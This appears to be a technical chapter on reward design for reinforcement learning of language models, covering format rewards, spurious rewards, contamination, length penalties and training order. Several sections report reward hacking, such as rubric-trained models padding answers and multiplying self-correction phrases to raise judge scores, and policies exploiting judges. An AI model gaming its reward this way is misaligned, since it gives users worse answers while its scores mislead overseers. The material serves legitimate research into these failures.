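The first formula is from SRaR. The table gives the GRPO advantages for three groups of four responses. In the last group, the malformed response lacks the reasoning tags but has its answer in a box, so the answer check can still read the answer.

| Placement | Original group (A, B, C, D) | All wrong, one malformed | All right, one malformed |
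|---|---|---|---|
| Added term | +1.00, +1.00, −0.89, −1.10 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| Precondition | +1.00, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0 for all | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| Penalty on any response | +1.00, +1.00, −0.90, −1.09 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| Penalty on correct responses only | +1.00, +1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0 for all | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |

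Penalizing every response that has a bad format is almost the same as adding a reward for a good format. Subtracting 0.1 for a bad format and adding 0.1 for a good one differ by a constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. A penalty differs from an added reward only if it applies to some responses and not others, or if it grows with the number of violations. A penalty that grows suits agents that make dozens of tool calls, where requiring correct format for any reward would erase all the credit because of one malformed call.

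Early in training, adding a format term to the reward has a clear advantage over making correct format a precondition for any reward, because the model can learn the format before it can solve the problems. Suppose a model uses the right format in 5 per cent of its responses and answers a fifth of those correctly. With the precondition, only 1 per cent of responses earn a reward, and about 15 per cent of groups of sixteen contain one. With the added term, well-formed responses earn a reward even when the answer is wrong, and 56 per cent of groups contain at least one.

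Verma warns that the model may learn the format and then stop improving. The format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the total reward makes the run look healthy. Verma suggests giving the format reward only when the answer is correct, which avoids this failure but also removes the help that reward gives early in training.

Later, once nearly every response complies, a precondition does little harm and suits formats that other software has to read. It also stops a judge from rewarding a response that the software can't use. With the rubric added on the 0-to-1 scale, a precondition would remove the 0.3 that D earns for its partial reasoning. That would lower the group's mean and so raise the advantage of C, the polished wrong answer, from −0.41 to −0.24.

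### When a small weight becomes the whole lesson

In the original group, format matters roughly a ninth as much as correctness, as you would expect from its weight of 0.1, and it changes C's and D's advantages by about 0.1. This ratio doesn't hold in a group where every answer is wrong.

Suppose four wrong responses include one with a malformed answer. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.0433. The advantages are

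$$\frac{0.1 - 0.075}{0.0433} = +0.58 \;\text{(three times)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.075}{0.0433} = -1.73$$

A weight of 0.01 would give the same result, for the same reason that narrower bands don't help HERO in such groups. The advantages are also the same as those the answer check alone gives to three correct responses and one wrong one. The update is therefore as strong as one based on correctness, but it teaches only format. It also makes every token of three wrong solutions more likely, including those containing the mistakes.

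Early in training, this amplification is useful because it lets a small weight teach the policy the format. Later it wastes updates. If 99 per cent of responses are well-formed, about 15 per cent of all-wrong groups of sixteen contain a format error. Usually there is only one, and that response gets an advantage of −3.87 while each of the other fifteen wrong answers gets +0.26. All-wrong groups can be very common on hard problems. Verma reports a 32-billion-parameter model for which about 70 per cent of training steps contained no correct answer. With only an answer check, those steps had no effect. If a format term had been added, any of those steps that contained a format error would have trained the model on format alone.

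*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) analyses the corresponding problem for groups in which every answer is right. It standardizes each reward separately, as GDPO does. If one of eight correct responses scores 0.01 lower than the rest on a secondary reward, its standardized rewards sum to −2.47. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, where only the right ones earn the secondary reward, the sum for each wrong answer is −1.87. A trivial flaw in a correct response can therefore be penalized more than a wrong answer. Near the end of training in one run, 16 per cent of the maths groups had full marks for every response.

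Their solution gives the same secondary score to every response with full marks for correctness. They tested it on length rewards and a reward model's scores. Applied to format, it would stop a missing tag from dominating the training signal in a group where every response is correct, but the policy would also get no signal from that group to restore the tag.

Another solution is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Three answers in the all-wrong group would then get advantages of +0.025 and the fourth would get −0.075, while the right answers in the original group would get about +0.48. Weng and colleagues skip it because division gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. In their test, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division. But amplifying small reward differences may be what teaches the format, since the tool-calling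 model that Liu and colleagues trained without the division never learned its format. A designer could keep the division until the model follows the format reliably and then remove it.

DAPO's filter for uninformative groups can also help if it discards groups with identical answer-check results, including the group whose answers are all wrong. Filtering on total reward would keep that group, because the format term makes the totals differ.

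When every answer is wrong, mixing easier problems into the training data can also get training started, without format credit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several methods on a task that the starting model never solved. Adding easier problems worked with an ordinary answer check, while models trained with the methods designed for this situation still solved nothing in the test set. The easier problems give the policy correct answers to learn from, which format credit can't do.

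### Rewarding format alone

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on format credit alone sometimes improves mathematics, which suggests that format credit can teach more than format. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

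| Reward | What earned it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | A correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | A majority answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty answer box | +13.8 |

Rewarding format alone produced almost half the gain of the true reward. On the 2024 AIME competition, it raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 15.3 for the true reward. On the 2025 competition, whose questions were newer than the model's training data, the true reward had a clear advantage.

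The results depended heavily on the model. Rewards unrelated to correctness also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, though random rewards were less reliable on the smaller ones. With the same rewards, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65 per cent of its answers although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Training with the format reward raised the share of answers with code to around 90 per cent. When the team gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the improvement disappeared.

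A prompt that made the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, slightly more than the format reward did. The same prompt lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, which often wrote code but did so poorly, the format reward alone hurt performance, but rewarding the format only in answers without Python raised the score by 8.9 points.

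Random rewards can't favour code directly, so their effect needs another explanation. Shao and colleagues, in their February 2026 revision, point to GRPO's clipping rule, which at the common setting lets an update raise a token's probability by up to a fifth. For a token that starts at 0.9, that limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never restricts it. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Runs with clipping showed this pattern, while runs without it rose or fell by chance.

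### Contamination and undermeasured starting points

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler explanation, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly.

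The team then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers damaged the model. This is good evidence that bad rewards don't help in general, but long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in ways other than being new. The team also didn't test a reward for format alone, so the experiment doesn't settle what a format reward does on unseen problems.

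Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent improvement from training only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it could already reach without the template. In a 2025 essay on *Spurious Rewards* and other papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model under simple, standard prompting.

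### The debate in 2026

Several later experiments fit the contamination account. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model trained on published data, reports no gain from random rewards and treats this as a sign that the test problems hadn't leaked into the model's training data. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that random rewards also failed on newly generated arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internal activity of the retrained Qwen model and attributes its large gains to memorized answers. The model's small gain on LiveMathBench came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and may reflect better formatting.

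But contamination can't explain everything. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 on synthetic problems. They compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from slightly later, after the model had started on more task-focused data. In 16 paired runs, both checkpoints trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had generated the responses, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

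In another test, the team replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. Some of this gain could be format learning, because the instruction specified the answer's format, and the best run is weak evidence of how a typical run would perform. Still, memorized test answers are an unlikely cause when the test problems are synthetic.

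*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the original model as competing explanations and leaves the question open. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and more than one explanation may be right. There is more agreement that the effect depends on the model's earlier training, and that a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful.

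### Crediting a gain to the rubric

When a model improves after training with a rubric, an answer check and a format reward, the rubric may account for little of the improvement. Comparison with the untrained model is especially weak evidence for the rubric when testing Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, because training with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points. The rubric's contribution is the improvement over a run with the same prompt, answer check and format reward but no rubric.

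A stricter control would keep the rubric scores but shuffle them among the responses in each group. The shuffled scores have the same mean and spread, so they have the same influence on the advantages, but they no longer identify the better responses. Any gain that remains after shuffling didn't come from the judge's assessments. Repeating the comparison on a second model family and on problems newer than both models would guard against the effects that Shao's and Wu's teams found.

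Evaluation scores can also rise because a model's answer format has changed, even if its ability hasn't. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the outputs of four 7-billion-parameter models trained on checkable problems and their base models. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models' average gain over their base models was 22.5 points with answer extractors copied from public code, but only 4.0 with an extractor that also accepted answers stated in the text. About 82 per cent of the original gain therefore came from putting answers in a form the copied extractors could read.

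The effect was only about 2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, whose base model already used the box when asked. It was close to zero on ordinary maths problems, where the models boxed nearly all the answers they stated both before and after training. Rescoring requires no new training, so Lyu recommends running a second extractor on the same outputs and reporting how often the first one finds an answer in the base model's outputs.

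In SRaR, the effect of the step format is hard to separate from the effect of the rubric. Removing the step-format instruction lowered the average almost to DAPO's, but it also prevented the judge from matching criteria to steps. The drop therefore includes both effects. A run with the step headers and the format reward but no rubric would separate them.

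## Adding a length penalty

Every criterion in the rubric for the square-root problem gives points for something the response includes, such as an explanation, a full set of steps or a final check, and none deducts points for repetition or padding. During training, writing more can raise a policy's score on this rubric and rarely lowers it, so engineers who use rubric scores often add a length penalty to the reward.

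### Why rubric scores lengthen responses

Other rubrics have the same imbalance. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as three named symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent.

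The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, and its average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For a given prompt, longer responses tended to meet more of the criteria that required including something (a correlation of 0.525), but length had no clear relationship with meeting the criteria about errors. Three stronger models rated the responses without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, they scored the trained model 1.1 points higher than the original for completeness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

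Rubrics don't always have this effect. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a project on health advice, rubric training shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364. The type of training prompt also affects length. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained with a learned reward model on different mixtures of prompts. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the original model averaged 668 tokens. Training on maths prompts cut this to 400, while training on chat prompts raised it to 729. Answers to maths problems stayed close to their original length in every run. Engineers should therefore track length separately for each kind of task, because an overall average could hide growth in one of them.

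Responses can also become too short. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing. With rubric rewards alone, responses grew until training became unstable. Adding a length penalty kept their length steady. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a length term that is non-zero only below 200. The term presumably discourages very short responses, since responses in that project had been getting shorter. Adding it to a rubric-based reward improved the best validation accuracy by 4.7 per cent.

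### Looping and self-correction

Some of the extra length comes from responses that keep revising the same work. When testing SRaR, Xie and colleagues looked for this in 960 responses per model to problems from the 2025 AIME competition. They counted a response as looping if it met any of four conditions:

- It contained more than 20 self-correction phrases.
- It started again at "Step 1".
- It repeated a step heading.
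- More than 10 per cent of its paragraphs were duplicates.

| Model | Looping responses | Self-correction phrases per response | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Trained with one rubric-based reward per response | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| Trained with SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

Xie and colleagues argue that rubric scores reward visible effort, such as checking and correcting, so the model learns to produce more of it. The increase in self-correction phrases, from 0.9 to 25.4 per response, is better evidence for this than the looping rate, which doesn't support it alone because the untrained model looped more often than the rubric-trained one.

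The two models also seem to have looped in different ways. The untrained model averaged 0.9 revision phrases per response, so at most 4.3 per cent of its responses could have contained more than 20. Nearly all its looping must therefore have been repeated headings or paragraphs. After rubric training, the model corrected itself far more. On one geometry problem it wrote 30,922 characters, including 34 revision phrases, and ran out of space before giving an answer. The SRaR model solved the same problem in 6,640 characters.

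The analysis doesn't include a model trained on correct answers alone, so some of the added self-correction may come from reinforcement learning in general. SRaR looped less often, but its responses weren't always shorter. During training of the 32-billion-parameter model, they were about as long as those from the single rubric reward, and both were longer than DAPO's. On the hardest fifth of OlympiadBench, SRaR's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 3,645 tokens, compared with 5,933 for the single rubric reward.

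### Hard limits and soft ramps

Every training run has a maximum response length. A response that reaches it is cut off before the final answer, so the answer check usually marks it wrong. *DAPO* warns that this adds noise to training, because sound reasoning gets a bad score for being long. One remedy is to leave truncated responses out of the update. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) instead gives them a reward of −1, penalizing them more than ordinary wrong answers.

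DAPO's penalty is a ramp that starts before the limit. For a response of length $L$, a limit $L_{\max}$ and a ramp of width $L_s$, the training code adds this term to the reward:

$$p(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le L_{\max} - L_s \\[4pt] -\dfrac{L - (L_{\max} - L_s)}{L_s} & L_{\max} - L_s < L \le L_{\max} \\[8pt] -1 & L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

DAPO dates from March 2025, but its ramp is still common. *ReSPO* (2026) starts the ramp at 4,096 tokens and ends it at 8,192. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses the same kind of ramp over 2,048 tokens.

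The ramp's effect depends on the scale of the answer check. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct response with the full penalty of −1 earns 0 and still scores higher than a short wrong one. If the answer check returns 1 or 0 instead, both responses earn 0. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty for this reason.

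A penalty that ramps up near the length limit mainly discourages excessively long responses. DAPO's penalty starts too late to affect any of the four responses to the square-root problem. Response B needs 9,000 tokens, so it couldn't finish within ReSPO's limit.

### A bonus for short responses

To make the policy prefer shorter answers even well below the limit, a designer might add one point for any response under 4,000 tokens. With the answer check and the rubric on the 0-to-1 scale, the rewards are then 2.5 for A, 1.9 for B, 1.9 for C and 1.3 for D. C ties with B because its length bonus makes up for its wrong answer. Since 1.9 is also the group's mean, both get an advantage of zero, and training doesn't reinforce B's correct solution.

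Normalizing each reward separately makes this worse. B is the only long response, so its standardized length score is −1.73, while the others each get +0.58. The three standardized rewards add up to +0.54 for C and +0.23 for B.

The designer can instead give the bonus only for correct answers. The rewards become 2.5, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.3, so B is one point ahead of C. If the rubric score also counts only for correct answers, the rewards become 2.5, 1.9, 0 and 0.

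Even then, A outranks B under every version. B scores 0.4 points higher than A for its better explanation but loses a full point for its length. If the designer prefers B's explanation to A's brevity, the bonus has to be below 0.4.

### Testing a conditioned length reward

Liu and colleagues compared plain and conditioned length rewards on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it for 500 steps on competition maths, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In the conditioned version, a response earned the length point only if its answer was correct. The table gives results for the 2024 AIME and for MATH, an easier set of competition problems.

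| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

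With the plain reward, the model learned to keep nearly every response short but became less accurate on AIME. Conditioning the reward raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but more responses were long. Only GDPO with the conditioned reward beat the untrained model on AIME. Its lead of 2.3 points is about eleven answers out of 480, so it's safer to conclude that this version avoided the loss of accuracy than that it made the model better at math.

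Conditioning fixes two problems with the plain reward. The plain reward gives one point to both a long correct response and a short wrong one, as it did with B and C. When every answer in a group is wrong, it also reinforces the shortest ones, as an ungated search penalty would.

### Comparing lengths within a group

A fixed target of 4,000 tokens may be generous for an easy problem and far too short for a hard one. Kimi k1.5, a model that Moonshot released in early 2025, instead compared each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

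$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}} - L_{\text{shortest}}}$$

A correct response gets $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong response also gets $\lambda_i$ when $\lambda_i$ is negative, as a penalty for being long. Otherwise it gets 0, so it can't gain points for being short. In the group of four, A gets +0.5, B gets −0.5, and C and D get 0.

This formula uses only relative length, so A and B would still differ by a full point if A had 3,000 tokens, B had 3,100, and C and D fell in between. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed with the Kimi k1.5 method and attributes this to the lack of a correctness gate. The formula does have a partial gate, but in a group of wrong answers it still favours the shorter ones.

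Another method from 2025, by Arora and Zanette, penalizes only correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives its reward as

$$r_i = c_i \left(1 - \alpha \cdot \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{L_i - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the result of the answer check, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct responses to that prompt.

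Li and colleagues found that this gate didn't prevent harm on easy problems. On MATH-500, ordinary GRPO scored 87.2, while this method scored 76.0 at a strength of 0.01 and 60.5 at 0.2. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, its scores matched GRPO's. This is probably because easy prompts often produce groups in which every answer is correct. If the code divides by the standard deviation, it then amplifies even a very small length penalty, as it does a small format reward.

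### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li and colleagues designed their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), for graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones. It multiplies the reward $R_i$ by a factor that falls as the response gets longer relative to the group's average length $\bar L$:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, L_i / \bar L}$$

When a response's score is multiplied by a length factor, a response that scores zero can't gain by being short, and a high-scoring response loses more points for the same length than a low-scoring one. The penalty therefore works like a gate but needs no threshold, which suits rubric scores. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses an earlier version of this method, multiplying a judge's score by a length factor. The paper added the factor after answers grew longer without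 becoming more effective.

The table shows the advantages for the group of four when the answer check and the rubric are added before normalizing. The last row uses $\alpha = 0.33$, the value Li and colleagues chose.

| Length rule | A: correct, 3,000 tokens | B: correct, 9,000 tokens | C: wrong, 3,000 tokens | D: wrong, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.58 | +1.24 | −0.41 | −1.40 |
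| Bonus for any short response | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Bonus only if correct | +1.29 | +0.59 | −0.59 | −1.29 |
| Bonus and rubric only if correct | +1.25 | +0.71 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Kimi k1.5 | +1.36 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −1.36 |
| GR³ | +1.00 | +0.78 | −0.26 | −1.52 |

GR³ discourages C less than the conditioned bonus does, because C still earns most of its rubric score. Multiplying the reward by a length factor limits how much a response can gain by being short, but it doesn't replace a gate on correctness.

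The method also needs rewards that are never negative. If a wrong answer earned −1, as in DAPO, the factor would change it to −0.82 at C's length and −0.60 at B's. Training would then favour longer wrong answers.

To choose $\alpha$, Li and colleagues ran a short trial and took the largest value that almost never gave a negative advantage to a response with the group's top reward and average length. They also discarded groups in which every response earned the top reward, which avoids the problem with easy prompts.

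Li and colleagues tested GR³ on chat prompts using a reward model's scores. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6, but doubled its average response length from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR³ reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. With Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 and lengthened the model's answers from 737 tokens to 1,993. GR³ scored 44.1 with 859 tokens. These results are encouraging for rubric training because rubrics also give graded scores, but Li and colleagues didn't test GR³ with a rubric.

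### The cost on hard problems

Length limits lower scores most on problems that need long reasoning. When Li and colleagues cut off training responses at about 4,000 tokens, the model scored 32.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 41.0 for ordinary GRPO. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it scored 34.8. On MATH-500, the same limits changed the score by less than a point.

Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Before training, 71.3 per cent of its AIME responses exceeded 4,000 tokens and its accuracy was 63.7 per cent. With the plain length reward, accuracy fell to 54.6 per cent under GRPO and 56.9 per cent under GDPO. The test allowed up to 32,000 tokens, but the model had learned to reason more briefly.

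Two recipes from 2026 reduce the length penalty on difficult prompts. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a penalty that increases as a response nears the length limit. For correct responses, it multiplies this penalty by the share of rollouts that solved the problem. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, that response receives at most a sixteenth of the maximum penalty. Wrong responses receive the unscaled penalty however hard the problem is. When no rollout succeeds, this still favours shorter failures, although only responses close to the limit are penalised.

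*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains models to judge code, sets stricter conditions for the penalty. A response loses points only if it earns at least 0.9 before the penalty, is long for its group, and belongs to a group in which at least a quarter of the responses share the top reward. The project also applies the penalty only in certain phases of training, an approach adapted from Moonshot's. Compared with a run from the same checkpoint without length control, the phased penalty shortened responses, reduced timeouts and avoided a late fall in the average reward.

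Leaving a length penalty on all the time worked less well. In a comparison run, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, and the median number of interaction turns fell from 10 to 7. The success rate for "hacks", which in competitive programming are inputs that make a faulty program fail, fell from 62.3 to 59.1 per cent.

It therefore seems sensible to treat runaway responses separately from wordy ones. A penalty that increases near the length limit can apply to every response, because a solution that loops until it runs out of space is useless on any problem. Below that range, a preference for shorter responses should apply only to successful ones, and mainly on problems that the policy often solves.

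### When shorter answers are no better

On open-ended prompts there may be no answer check to gate the penalty, and shortening a response doesn't necessarily improve it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics whose criteria are added up in the usual way. After training, the model's answers were four times as long, and its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

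Halving the maximum response length made the answers 42 per cent shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only to 27.1. The proposed explanation is that a weighted sum lets a response make up for missing an important criterion by meeting easy ones. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as the right decision about emergency care, and it's much easier to produce. A shorter limit leaves that incentive in place. The experiment lowered the limit instead of adding a length term to the reward, so a well-designed penalty might do somewhat better.

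Changing how the criteria were combined helped more. When related criteria earned credit only if the response met all of them, the score rose to 34.9 with the wording unchanged. The full method, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit if the response meets that group's failure condition, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score to 36.8. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training, because covering another group of criteria earned more points. Even a better rubric may therefore need a length penalty.

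## Training on checkable and judged tasks together or in stages

A general-purpose model has to learn both from prompts that a program can grade and from prompts that need a judge. Joint training can mix both in every batch, while staged training finishes one kind of task before starting the next. A team can also alternate between them in shorter blocks, or train a separate specialist for each task and combine the specialists afterwards.

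### What each arrangement changes

Training in stages can make a model forget skills it learned earlier. Every update changes weights that all tasks share, and once training moves on from maths problems, the policy no longer loses reward for getting worse at them. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's report on a staged recipe, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on fixed examples. The policy writes its own training responses, so earlier behaviours keep appearing in them and persist if they still earn reward. The rewards for different tasks also tend to agree, since less repetition, for example, helps with almost any task. Wang and colleagues expect forgetting mainly when a later reward contradicts an earlier one on similar prompts, for instance by favouring short answers after an earlier stage favoured detailed ones.

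Joint training covers every task throughout the run, but the tasks' updates can interfere with each other. For example, a program that checks whether a summary stays within 300 words gives full marks to a badly written one of 290 words, while a judge rewards good writing on another prompt in the same batch. These two updates can partly cancel. If the tasks are split into stages instead, the later update tends to override the earlier one.

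Joint training can also waste computing time, because in a simple implementation every update waits for the longest response and the slowest grader. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding stage in which testing the 2,048 programs from each step took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. Checking a maths answer is orders of magnitude faster, so maths responses in the same batch would mostly be waiting for the coding tests to finish. Coding responses could also be up to 118,000 tokens long, compared with up to 16,000 in the stage that trained on human preferences.

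The choice between joint and staged training also determines how long the policy has to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Wolfe notes that rule-based rewards allow longer training runs because they are harder to exploit than learned reward models. A joint run uses the judge throughout, whereas a staged run can limit its use to a few hundred steps. But a joint run also has checkable problems in its batches, so the policy loses some reward if it learns a habit that raises the judge's scores but damages reasoning. Those problems can also help keep the judge accurate, and Moonshot used them this way for Kimi K2.

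Alternating between blocks of checkable and judged tasks gives the model less time to forget one kind while it trains on the other, and the engineer can end a judged block early if the judge's scores start to look suspicious. Moonshot alternated phases with and without a token budget when training Kimi K2.5. This is some evidence that a policy can train with a reward that switches on and off, but it doesn't show that alternating between checkable and judged prompts works better than mixing them.

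### Joint, staged and merged training compared

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison at Huawei. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,000 maths problems, roughly as many coding problems, 5,500 general-knowledge questions and 6,650 creative-writing prompts. Programs graded everything except the creative writing, for which a judge compared each response with a reference and gave 1 if it preferred the model's response, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

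The joint run drew each batch at random from all the examples. The staged run used the same examples but trained on coding first, then maths, then general questions, and finally writing. The team also trained four specialist models and merged their weights with a method designed to reduce conflicts between their changes.

| Training | Maths | General questions | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
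| None | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Only the task tested | 56.9 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| Merged specialists | 54.8 | 49.8 | 34.4 | 67.5 |
| Joint | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| Staged, best order | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Averaged over the four columns, staged training scored 58.1, joint training 54.7 and merging 51.6. Staged training led joint training by 3.4 points and merging by 6.4, which the team reports as relative gains of 6.2 and 12.4 per cent.

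Some of staged training's leads over joint training are weaker than they look. More than half of its 5.6-point lead in maths comes from one small competition set, AMC 2023, on which it scored 70.0 and joint training scored 51.0. Without that set, the lead is 3.0 points. The 1.2-point difference in writing scores is smaller than the uncertainty of about 2 points that the team gives for that test. The leads of more than 3 points on coding and general questions are better evidence that joint training hurt performance.

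Merging beat joint training on coding and general questions, but on writing, the only judged task, it scored below the untrained model.

### Why the order matters

Li and colleagues chose the order by measuring how training on each task alone affected the others. Training on general questions cut the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0, while training on writing barely changed the score for general questions (42.0, compared with 41.5), so general questions should come before writing. Maths training lowered the score for general questions to 37.9, so maths should come before both.

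The same measurements give a rough forecast for any order. The method assumes that a later stage multiplies the accuracy on an earlier task by the same ratio as it did when the policy trained on that later task alone. Training on general questions brings their score to 51.3, and a writing stage should then change it to

$$51.3 \times \frac{42.0}{41.5} = 51.9$$

The measured score was 52.2. With four tasks there are 24 possible orders, and this method needs only four training runs to compare them.

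Training in stages can be worse than mixing the tasks if the order is poor. In two runs that began with general questions, the final scores on those questions were 39.0 and 36.3, below both the joint run's 48.8 and the untrained model's 41.5. The result therefore supports staging only in a well-chosen order. The comparison is also slightly biased towards staged training, because the team used test scores when ranking the orders. This probably made little difference, since the chosen order ranked second of the 24 on both the test data and separate validation data.

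The forecast was less accurate for writing. In a run where coding and maths training came after the writing stage, the method predicted a writing score of 73.1, but the model scored about 82. Li and colleagues attribute the error to changes in entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Coding and maths training lowered entropy on every task, while writing training raised it.

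They tested this explanation by changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are. Training on writing at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1.0 raised the writing score from 78.3 to 82.5. Training on general questions at 1.2 instead of 1.0 lowered their score from 51.4 to 13.9. Lower entropy seems to help writing and higher entropy seems to harm factual answers, which is a reason to put open-ended tasks last. But raising the temperature only roughly imitates the effect of a writing stage, and it did far more damage than either poor order.

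### When published recipes use the judge

Labs use preference and rubric rewards at very different points in training. Few compared their order with a run that trained on checkable and judged tasks together, so most of these recipes show that an approach can work without showing that it works best.

| Recipe | Order of training | Preference or rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Reasoning; supervised fine-tuning; reasoning again, with general prompts added late | Last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage |
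| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Worked examples; reasoning; supervised fine-tuning; general tasks | Final stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One stage for reasoning, agent and general prompts | Alongside the checkable tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | Preferences; instruction following; maths; coding; software engineering | First stage, about 800 steps |
| Yang and colleagues | Instruction following; several tasks together; distillation; preferences; long documents; coding; software engineering | About 30 steps, midway |

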